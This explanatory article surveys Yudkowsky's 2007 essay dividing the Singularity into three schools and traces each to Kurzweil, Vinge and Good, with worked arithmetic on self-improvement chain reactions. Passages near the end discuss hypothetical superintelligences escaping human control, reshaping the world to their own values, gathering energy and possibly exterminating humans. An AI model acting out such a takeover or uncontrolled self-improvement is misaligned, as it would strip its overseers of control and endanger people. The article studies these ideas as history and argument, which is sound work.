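# Yudkowsky's "Three Major Singularity Schools": Accelerating Change, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion

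## The 2007 talk and essay

The technological Singularity is a disputed name for a future break in history that technology would cause, usually by producing minds smarter than human ones. People who expect such a break disagree about what it would consist of. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that the word covered three separate theses. Accelerating Change is the thesis that technological progress feeds on itself and so keeps speeding up. Event Horizon is the thesis that smarter-than-human minds will make the future radically strange, perhaps beyond all prediction. Intelligence Explosion is the thesis that intelligence able to improve intelligence forms a feedback loop. Yudkowsky presented the division in a conference talk in early September 2007 and published it at the end of that month as a short essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools".

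Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a California nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, its executive director, Tyler Emerson (2007), described the institute's field as the science of safe advanced AI, by which he meant systems that improve themselves. He billed Yudkowsky as a pioneer of "Friendly AI", the attempt to build such systems so that they treat humans well. In 2006, the institute had started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The second Summit was on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. The journalist Ronald Bailey (2007) put the audience at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, while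 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), who spoke there, put it at about 1,000 in *The Singularity Summit 2007*.

### The talk

Yudkowsky spoke on the Saturday morning, after a keynote by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of all the talks, gives his title as "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought".

In Bailey's account, published on 11 September, Yudkowsky began with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Vinge had found it hard to write stories about a future with greater-than-human intelligence, because humans would be to that intelligence as ants are to humans. He compared such a future to a black hole, whose event horizon no outside observer can see past. Kurzweil represented the second school, which Bailey calls "Accelerationist". Yudkowsky traced the third to the mathematician I. J. Good. On this view,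 technology comes from applying intelligence, so applying technology to intelligence itself creates a loop in which a mind can bootstrap its way to superintelligence, far beyond any human across nearly all intellectual tasks.

To show how far such a loop might go, Yudkowsky imagined a mind that thinks faster than a person but not necessarily better. Computer hardware switches far faster than brain cells fire. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's worth of thinking in about 31 seconds.

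Bailey quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion about the three schools: "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." For instance, someone could expect computing power to climb steadily for a century and still deny that any machine will redesign itself. Someone else could expect one software discovery to lead to an intelligence explosion, with no steady climb before it.

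Two people in the audience recorded parts of the talk that Bailey left out. David Orban (2007), in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, noted a remark that criticism of the "bold" thesis of accelerating change need not affect its core. Orban also noted an argument, which Yudkowsky borrowed from Geordie Rose of the quantum computing company D-Wave, that a computer from 1977 running 2007 algorithms would beat a computer from 2007 running 1977 algorithms. Yudkowsky used this to show that a software breakthrough could lower the threshold for the Singularity. If he was right, nobody can predict when AI will arrive from hardware trends alone.

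The other listener, Anne Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, reported that the schools were "logically distinct" and that their core or bold claims could support or contradict each other. Corwin then dismissed the first school as mostly absurd because a trend that looks tidy on a graph in hindsight may not help predict the future. That objection applies only to the bold thesis, not to the claim that change speeds up. Dismissing the school on that basis confuses the two claims, which Yudkowsky warned against, according to Orban's note.

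### The essay

"Three Major Singularity Schools" appeared on the institute's blog on 30 September. MIRI's archived copy opens with the words "I've noticed that", which are missing from the copy on Yudkowsky's own website. The phrase suits the essay, since he presents the schools as an observation about how people were arguing and quotes none of the advocates he names. For each school he gives a core claim, which is the modest version of the thesis, and a strong claim (previously called "bold"), which is the ambitious version.

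| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives. But technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential. Forecasters can therefore say with fair precision when new technologies, AI among them, will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, Alvin Toffler(?), John Smart |
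| Event Horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind and weirder than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do. The future after its creation is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. Minds smarter than any human could use technology to make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop. | The loop runs away ("FOOM"): each improvement sets off more than one other on average, and superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the climb. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

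Yudkowsky put the question mark after Toffler's name himself and does not explain it. Toffler's best-known book, *Future Shock* (1970), is about how badly people cope with rapid change, which fits the core claim better than the strong one. Yudkowsky places himself in the third school, so he is classifying a dispute in which he takes a side.

An exchange at the Summit illustrates the distinction between core and strong claims. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating in general. Bailey reports him pointing out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil, who took part by video link, replied that he was mostly talking about information technology, and that output figures don't capture how much better products have become. Norvig's figures bear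 on the core claim because they concern whether change speeds up at all. Evidence that a forecast had missed its date would have counted only against the strong claim.

The Event Horizon school's strong claim rests on an argument from chess. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So a person who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot reliably predict its moves. In Yudkowsky's account, the school extends this argument from a chess computer to a superhuman mind, and from the mind's moves to the whole future it shapes.

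Yudkowsky compares the Intelligence Explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. In a lump of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies away if each split causes fewer than one more on average, and grows if each causes more than one. Similarly, if one improvement in intelligence sets off *k* others on average, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. At *k* = 0.9 the series stops after a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 improvements on average. At *k* = 1.1 the fiftieth round contains about 117, and every later round is bigger. Yudkowsky puts the threshold at "1.000" and adds that growth above it need not follow a smooth exponential.

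The essay's thesis is that the three core claims support each other, while the three strong claims tend to contradict each other. Yudkowsky does not argue for the first point, but it is easy to see how the core claims support each other. If technology speeds up, the means of improving minds arrive sooner. Once improved minds exist, they make the world stranger and speed up technology further.

Yudkowsky gives one example of the contradiction. A forecaster takes Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of things in 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because the forecaster is trying to outguess minds smarter than any human. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. Human engineers, working at the speed of human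 neurons, produced the curve. After smarter-than-human AI, the designers would run at the speed of transistors, and there is no reason for the old doubling time to hold. On the figures from the talk, a mind a million times faster than ours would do the two years of thinking behind one doubling in about a minute. Factories and laboratories would not automatically keep pace, which may be why Yudkowsky mentions nanotechnology (construction at the scale of molecules) alongside the faster minds.

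In the example, Yudkowsky contrasts Accelerating Change with each of the other two schools. He gives no comparable example for Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion, though his general statement covers that pair too.

Yudkowsky had met many definitions of the Singularity besides those of the three schools, but he set most of them aside because they lacked separate premises and conclusions. In his view, a school of thought, or even a thesis, needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition". The argument for the Intelligence Explosion, for example, is that intelligence produces technology and technology can improve intelligence, so a feedback cycle can start. The one definition he rejects by name came from the Extropians, a 1990s movement that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Their FAQ had defined the Singularity as an inflection point, the steepest part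 of an S-shaped curve, where technological development is at its fastest and is about to slow. Yudkowsky does not deny that such a moment may come, but he asks what makes it interesting apart from its definition and what would follow if it did come, and he finds no answer to either question.

Yudkowsky closes by saying that the Event Horizon is the original meaning of "Singularity", because Vinge coined the word. But in 1958, before Vinge used it, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history.

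### What Yudkowsky was correcting

In the essay, Yudkowsky complains about people who mash the three schools into "Singularity paste", but he doesn't name any. A post about the Summit on the technology news site Slashdot, published three weeks earlier on 9 September, is a good example. *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (runamock, 2007) defined the Singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, beyond which the future becomes unpredictable, which is Vinge's thesis. It then presented Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion as a more daunting form of the same concept, although Good's thesis is a different one.

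According to Corwin, most people at the Summit who worked on AI used "Singularity" as shorthand for the point, or period, when an AI surpasses human intelligence in some important way. This usage is not a thesis by Yudkowsky's test either, because it names an event and leaves open what follows.

Yudkowsky is annoyed by the mixing of the three schools, but more so by what he calls the dreaded fourth meaning of the Singularity, "apocalyptism". He imagines someone reinventing it after reading a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and taking in none of the three theses. That person concludes that some crazy nerds think "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing is going to happen", and that the whole business is a geek religion. Apocalyptism has no premises to defend or refute.

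In the comments under the Slashdot post, an anonymous reader raised a real objection. Suppose the intelligence of the best machine a designer can build rises more slowly than the designer's own intelligence, so that a graph of the first against the second has a slope below 1. Self-improvement would then level off. This is the same threshold as in the chain reaction. With a slope of 0.9, each gain in the designer yields only nine tenths of that gain in the design. The next commenter joined in the mockery, jokingly telling the reader to stop bringing logic and mathematics into the "Nerd Rapture".

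Yudkowsky had once mixed the theses himself. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's Singularity from several writers. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguished three possible meanings of the word. Yudkowsky, still a teenager, contributed a manifesto in which all three of his later schools appear as parts of a single event.

That event had two stages. In the first, which he called "Horizon", the first transhuman minds begin to complicate history and progress accelerates, possibly for a generation. In the second, "Transcend", an AI able to enhance itself enters a cycle of positive feedback that could run its course in a fraction of a second. "Runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity," he wrote, and he applied the phrase to both stages. As for life afterwards, he answered the question with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Evolution,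 everyday physics and the game theory of mortals would all cease to be a guide. (His "Horizon" of 1998 is therefore a period before the break. In 2007 the "Event Horizon" is a limit on what anyone can foresee.)

The strong claims already conflict in this text. Yudkowsky said that he could not model the Singularity, but he also announced that human bodies and human society would not survive it, and that it would be a good thing. The text lacks only the strong form of Accelerating Change. He shared Vinge's guess that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2030, but he did not extrapolate a curve to get those dates, and he wrote that it would come when people made it.

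On his website, Yudkowsky has since called everything he produced in 2002 or earlier, including the manifesto, "completely obsolete". By 2007 he was explaining the subject differently. In a five-minute spoken introduction that year, he used only the Intelligence Explosion, which he credited to Good, and compared the start of the process to a pen balanced on its end, which falls the rest of the way once it tilts a little. He no longer dismissed the question of what comes afterwards. He said that all human minds occupy one small dot in the space of possible minds and that "AI" covers everything outside it, so the outcome depends on which kind of mind passes the tipping point. He told the audience that his own research was on keeping an AI's goals stable while it modifies itself.

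## The three theses in their holders' own terms

Kurzweil, Vinge and Good had all argued their cases in print before Yudkowsky sorted them into schools, and each accepted part of what the other two believed.

### Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that most long-range forecasts wrongly assume progress will continue at its present rate. He recalls a Nobel laureate telling a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the present rate, but he thinks the rate doubles every decade, so the same progress would take about 25 years. He doesn't show the calculation, but it works if each decade is counted at its final rate. The first decade then yields 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40, and half of the third another 40. Over a century, the same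 method gives 20,460 years' worth, which matches his forecast of about 20,000 for the 21st century. If the rate rises continuously, the total is closer to 15,000.

He says people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He explains the curve by a "law of accelerating returns", under which evolution, both biological and technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next. In a contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next design.

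Kurzweil accepts the usual objection that exponential growth always runs out of something, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food, but only for a single method, or "paradigm". Progress within a paradigm follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the method nears its limits. Engineers then move to another paradigm, and the successive S-curves together trace an exponential. His main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. The graph covers five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the last. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

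Four successful handovers are decent evidence that a fifth will come, but they don't guarantee it. Kurzweil (2006) later acknowledged this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, writing that anyone extending such a trend must check that new paradigms are available and will not saturate.

Kurzweil was also surprised that the graph's line bent upwards, because steady exponential growth would have appeared as a straight line on its logarithmic scale. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He explains the bend with a small model in which *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge (*V* = *aW*), and computers help to produce new knowledge (d*W*/d*t* = *bV*), so d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, which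 is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds *N*, the total spending on computers, which also grows exponentially because success attracts money. Knowledge now grows as d*W*/d*t* = *abNW*. Its growth rate, *abN*, rises exponentially too, and this is his second layer of exponential growth.

(The solution he prints has the square of time in its exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. His equations do give a double exponential, so the slip doesn't damage the argument.)

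The second layer therefore comes from investors, and the model assumes that their spending will keep growing. The model does not include machines taking over the research.

Kurzweil fitted a curve to the data in which $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 a second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computation around 2023, and as much as ten billion brains perform around 2049.

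These dates are for hardware only, which he calls necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. His better-known dates are for what hardware and software will achieve together. In two remarks quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He made the case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept both dates in its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

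Kurzweil also accepts the feedback loop of the Intelligence Explosion. In the 2001 essay he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than scientists today. They would first invent ways to become more intelligent. Once they were a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. This fits poorly with his own curve, on which computing power in 2050 still takes eight months to double.

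Kurzweil accepts less of the Event Horizon thesis. He wrote in 2001 that even present-day brains have enough power of abstraction "to make meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". He expected that life to remain human, because people would merge with their machines rather than be left behind. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, so no point on it can be special. Kurzweil agreed that the Singularity is not a single moment. He compared it to the event horizon around a black hole, where nothing is infinite but which is hard to see past. He argued that people can still infer what lies inside a black hole, and can similarly reason about what lies beyond the Singularity.

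### Norvig's objection

Norvig presented figures at the 2007 Summit to show that most of the economy does not behave like computer chips. But the steady 1.6 percent a year that he gave for world output is still exponential growth, doubling output about every 44 years. It lacks only Kurzweil's second layer, in which the growth rate itself rises. That steady rate can't have held for long. If it had held for 500 years, the world of 1507 would have produced about one 2,800th as much as the world of 2007, far too little to feed its people. Growth must have sped up before the century that Norvig measured. His figures are therefore compatible with the core claim as Yudkowsky words it, which compares the pace of change today with the pace 500 and 5,000 years ago. They do count against the view that the whole economy kept accelerating through the 20th century.

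Kurzweil answered that he was mostly talking about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. Bailey thought the second point was excellent and illustrated it with computer prices. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a new low-end iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. The iMac buyer got a vastly better machine but added less to recorded spending.

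The answer works for computers, but it limits Kurzweil's law to information technology, whereas in 2001 he had said that the law applied to "all of technology". Unmeasured quality also doesn't explain Norvig's other example, the lack of acceleration in life expectancy, because life expectancy isn't measured in prices.

An attendee's blog post, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), records more of the talk. Norvig said he was used to predicting improvements of one or two percent, but forecasts of human-level AI concern improvements of 100 percent or more. He had searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the words "unlike previous" and found that papers had announced breakthroughs in much the same way since 1968. He took this as a sign that no major discovery was close. This is weak evidence, since researchers may describe small and large advances in the same words.

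One of Norvig's own examples favoured Kurzweil, because it showed Arthur C. Clarke making the mistake that Kurzweil attributes to forecasters. In a 1986 novel set 1,500 years in the future, Clarke imagined an archive of a few billion pages that one user at a time could search in tens of seconds. According to Bailey, Norvig noted that Google had far surpassed this archive within about 20 years.

The two men agreed more about the Singularity itself. Norvig called it "a period, not a point" and expected people to look back and see that a big change had happened. Kurzweil had already told Kelly that it was not a discrete event.

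### Vinge and the opaque wall

Vinge came to the subject through his fiction. He says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that his first published piece on it was a short column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". He wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

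Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, turned the writer's difficulty into a general thesis. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by any of four routes:

- researchers build a superhumanly intelligent computer;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman;
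- biologists improve the human brain itself.

Vinge was more confident that people would create superhuman intelligence because there were several routes to it. He thought that improving people through better links to computers was probably much easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans.

Like Kurzweil, Vinge used the reasoning of Accelerating Change to estimate when the Singularity would come. Computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve", and three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on hardware. But he did not use the curve to describe the world after the Singularity.

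Vinge argues for a break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, by trial and error in the real world. Humans can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. Vinge also appeals to the experience of writers who try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" coming closer. He does not use the chess argument that Yudkowsky later gave the school.

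How much humans can foresee depends on the kind of superhuman mind. Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs faster, such as Yudkowsky's imagined thinker, which does a year of thinking every 31 seconds. A novelist could portray such a character by giving it ideas that took the novelist a long time to work out. "Strong superhumanity" describes a mind that differs in quality. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it would not, a human author with unlimited time might still be unable to think what a strongly superhuman character thinks.

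Vinge still describes some of what might lie beyond the singularity. He expects minds there to exchange thoughts at enormous bandwidth and to copy and merge parts of themselves, until the idea of a separate self weakens. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) says only that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Yudkowsky attributes a stronger claim to the Event Horizon school, absolute unpredictability, which is closer to Vinge's 1983 column than to these notes.

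Vinge relies on the Intelligence Explosion as well. In his 1993 paper he quotes Good's argument at length and writes that Good "captured the essence of the runaway". Vinge sees no reason why greater-than-human intelligence, once it drives progress, should not create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". But he adds that the runaway might never start if engineers can't automate the design of ever more complex hardware. Hardware performance would then level off, leaving some very powerful machines. In 2005 he suggested that the runaway might also fail if software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness, so that each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount to software effectiveness.

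In 1993, Vinge himself pointed to an earlier use of the word "singularity". In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) describes technology as speeding up towards a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam is paraphrasing a conversation between the two men and does not make clear which of them chose the word. Kurzweil later presented Ulam's sentence as a direct quotation from von Neumann.

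Vinge added the creation of something smarter than humans as the cause. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he says that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". Von Neumann's idea was that technology would become so advanced that the situation was unknowable. In Yudkowsky's terms, the remark that Ulam reported starts from the premise of Accelerating Change and reaches the conclusion of the Event Horizon without involving a superhuman mind.

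### Good and the last invention

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and those could design better ones again. Good says there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, because machines can make the rest. In the passage as Vinge quotes it, Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

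Much of Good's argument follows from his definition, since a machine that beats every human at everything intellectual also beats every human at designing machines. But Good compares it with "any man", and computers are the work of many people. A machine that outdoes each engineer in an industry might still design more slowly than the whole industry. The natural reply is to run many copies of it. Good's "unquestionably" is harder to defend, because the argument shows that the machine would be the best available designer, but not how much better its successor would be or how long the design would take. An explosion requires the gains to stay usefully large from one machine to the next.

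An earlier version, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), requires only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, so it need not surpass people at everything. Good expected it to free people from work. He thought that whether the result was "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Vinge complained in 1993 that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea, though Good had named the worst of them, extermination, in 1959.

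Good shares less with Kurzweil than Vinge does. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the 20th century, which proved wrong. He cites no curve to support the date in the surviving statements of his argument. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but thought the machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a vast number of operations at once.

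I. J. Good's view of what would follow the first ultraintelligent machine is close to Vinge's. He was willing to guess that this machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. But other machines would design its successors, and of those machines he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He expected the intelligence explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

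### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

Yudkowsky uses a comparison with nuclear fission to add a condition missing from Good's argument. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement. If this average, *k*, is just below 1, the chain dies out, but it may produce many improvements first. At *k* = 0.99, one initial improvement leads to 100 in total, counting itself, compared with 10 at *k* = 0.9. In a lab whose AI research was just short of the threshold, one breakthrough could set off dozens more before the chain died out.

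Above *k* = 1 the chain can sustain itself, but it need not be fast. At *k* = 1.01 each generation of improvements is 1 percent larger than the one before, so after 100 generations the improvements are about 2.7 times as large as in the first. Chains just above and just below the threshold would also look much the same early on. After ten generations, a chain at 0.99 has shrunk by about 10 percent and one at 1.01 has grown by about 10 percent.

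The chain's growth rate in calendar time depends on how long each generation lasts. If that time is *T*, the number of improvements per generation doubles every *T* × ln 2 / ln *k*. The table compares a generation of two years, roughly the doubling time in Moore's Law, with a generation of one minute, about the time Yudkowsky's million-fold faster thinker would need for the same work.

| *k* | Generations to double | Doubling time at two years per generation | Doubling time at one minute per generation |
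|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 70 | 139 years | 70 minutes |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 15 years | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 years | 1 minute |

With two-year generations, a chain at 1.01 is self-sustaining but too slow to call an explosion. With one-minute generations, the same chain doubles in little more than an hour. Crossing the threshold makes growth self-sustaining, but it is sudden only if generations are short. This is why Yudkowsky's strong claim has a second part, that progress will drop to "the characteristic timescale of transistors". The one-minute column also assumes that improvements require only thinking. If every improvement needs a new chip from a factory or a month-long experiment, *T* is at least a month however fast the designer thinks.

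Yudkowsky also requires the further improvements to be "of similar magnitude". If each improvement triggers 1.01 others, each 2 percent smaller than the one before, the number of improvements keeps growing but their combined size shrinks by about 1 percent per generation. The total gain then levels off at about 98 times the first improvement.

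## Whether the three-way division holds up

Yudkowsky wrote that the three strong claims "tend to contradict each other", but he worked through only one example, so readers have to infer the other contradictions from the claims' wording. Most of these contradictions depend on how far each claim extends beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human minds.

### The strong claims in pairs

Event Horizon's strong claim covers only the future after someone creates a smarter-than-human mind. A forecaster can use a curve to date that event without contradicting the claim, as Vinge himself did with hardware trends. The conflict begins with forecasts for later years. Kurzweil's curve for the computing power that $1,000 buys extends to 2049, two decades after his date for human-level AI. By then, he expects the people and machines designing computers to be far more intelligent than anyone today. He is predicting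 what they will achieve, which nobody can do if the strong claim is true.

Accelerating Change and the Intelligence Explosion conflict less than they seem to. A curve used only to predict when AI will arrive is compatible with an explosion afterward. Past that date, a runaway explosion rules out the old doubling time, but not every smooth curve. In 1996 Yudkowsky himself described a smooth curve that explodes, in which computing speed doubles every two "subjective" years of work, meaning two years as the designers experience them. If the designers run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The next takes one year, because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, so speed would become infinite by then if nothing stopped it. A forecaster who trusted this rule could hold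 the strong claims of both schools. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's 2007 example, which concerns only "our existing version of Moore's Law".

The clearest contradiction is between the strong claims of Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion. The Intelligence Explosion school claims that smarter-than-human minds will rapidly improve themselves and reach superintelligence before physical limits stop them. Nobody could know this if the future after such minds are created is absolutely unpredictable, as the strong Event Horizon claim holds. The conflict disappears if the Event Horizon school claims only that the details are unknowable. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends this milder position, arguing that nobody can say what ideas superintelligent beings will have, but that people can still expect profound changes.

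Event Horizon's strong claim, that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable", even contradicts its core claim, that this future will be "weirder by far than most science fiction". The core claim is a prediction, and if we can predict nothing, we can't rule out a dull future. Most of the problem comes from the word "absolutely", which is supported only by the argument from chess.

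### Predicting a stronger player

The chess argument is sound when limited to Deep Blue's moves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) makes the same point about AI in general, offering a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system.

The argument fails because someone who can't predict the moves may still be able to predict the future they bring about. A beginner playing Deep Blue has no idea what it will play but has every reason to expect to lose. Yudkowsky made this point himself a year after the essay, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", when he would guess the same moves for both, and answers that the belief lets him predict how the game will end. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an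 unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but can predict that they will arrive. The passenger only has to know that the friend wants to get there, drives well enough and knows the way.

A reader objected in the comments that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another replied that someone who knew the odds at every bounce could calculate that the ball will end up in the hole. To calculate that Kasparov will win, one would need to know not only the odds on each of his moves but also that he is trying to win.

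Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page setting out Yudkowsky's later position, explains why with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. If it has 20 legal moves and you can't tell them apart, you give each 5 percent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to get much better results. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

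Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of mind, in which people become less sure of a capable agent's actions but more sure of their outcome. He explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. So, in his own later view, the chess argument he gave for the Event Horizon school in 2007 supports much less than the school's strong claim.

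This may not allow anyone to predict much. It requires knowing the goal, as Deep Blue's programmers did because they had chosen it. The gap in skill also has to be large, which it wasn't in 1997, when Kasparov won one and drew three of his six games against Deep Blue. And "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions, so someone could be sure that a superintelligence will achieve its goal and still not know what the resulting world would look like.

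If the goal is also unknown, less can be predicted. In Arbital's example, people who find a giant alien machine could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. By the same reasoning, people could predict that a superintelligence would gather energy whatever its goals were, but they could not tell from this whether humans would survive.

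### A wall or a fog

Nine years before Yudkowsky's essay, critics were already disputing Vinge's claim that people could not know superhuman minds. In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity concept, and 13 did, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge noted in his reply that this claim drew the most frequent criticism. In earlier conversations, he had mostly met doubts that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

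Hanson's own comment disputed Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish, which have no hope of understanding us. He argued that goldfish fail because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, whereas humans can. Human sciences of the mind already describe many possible kinds of mind, some more capable than ours, and groups of people understand things that no single member does. Hanson thought our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon. He begged Vinge to disown the "opaque wall", because it had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point.

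In the open discussion that followed, one contributor pointed out that even insects model people better than the usual comparison suggests. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and that crude model often saves its life.

Understanding the general nature of a mind is far from knowing what it will do, so Hanson's argument removes the absolute barrier to prediction without making prediction any easier. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against it. His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but he found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In a post to the discussion that September, Vinge reduced his thesis to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

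Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, meaning a very fast passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He ranked second the outcome in which no Singularity happens because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Nobody who thought the future absolutely unpredictable would rank a hard takeoff above a gentle one. Yudkowsky names Vinge as the only advocate of the Event Horizon school, but by 1998 Vinge was defending something closer to the school's core claim than to absolute unpredictability.

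Bostrom based his objection on goals. He argued that a superintelligence with advanced technology will reshape the world to fit its values, and that its makers can influence those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence. Bostrom expected history to follow one of a few "tracks", each ending in a world arranged to serve one of those values. He thought many tracks would share some features, such as a superintelligence spreading through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

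He assumed that the machine would share its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. His forecast depends on that assumption, and by 2007 Yudkowsky was warning audiences that the process might produce many different kinds of mind.

Bostrom's practical objection doesn't need the assumption. If nobody can foresee anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it turn out well. In Bostrom (1997), *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing list post, he had also pointed out that defining the Singularity by unpredictability makes it depend on the observer. Even if change sped up enormously and machines improved themselves in rapid cycles, there would be no Singularity for anyone who could make a meaningful prediction.

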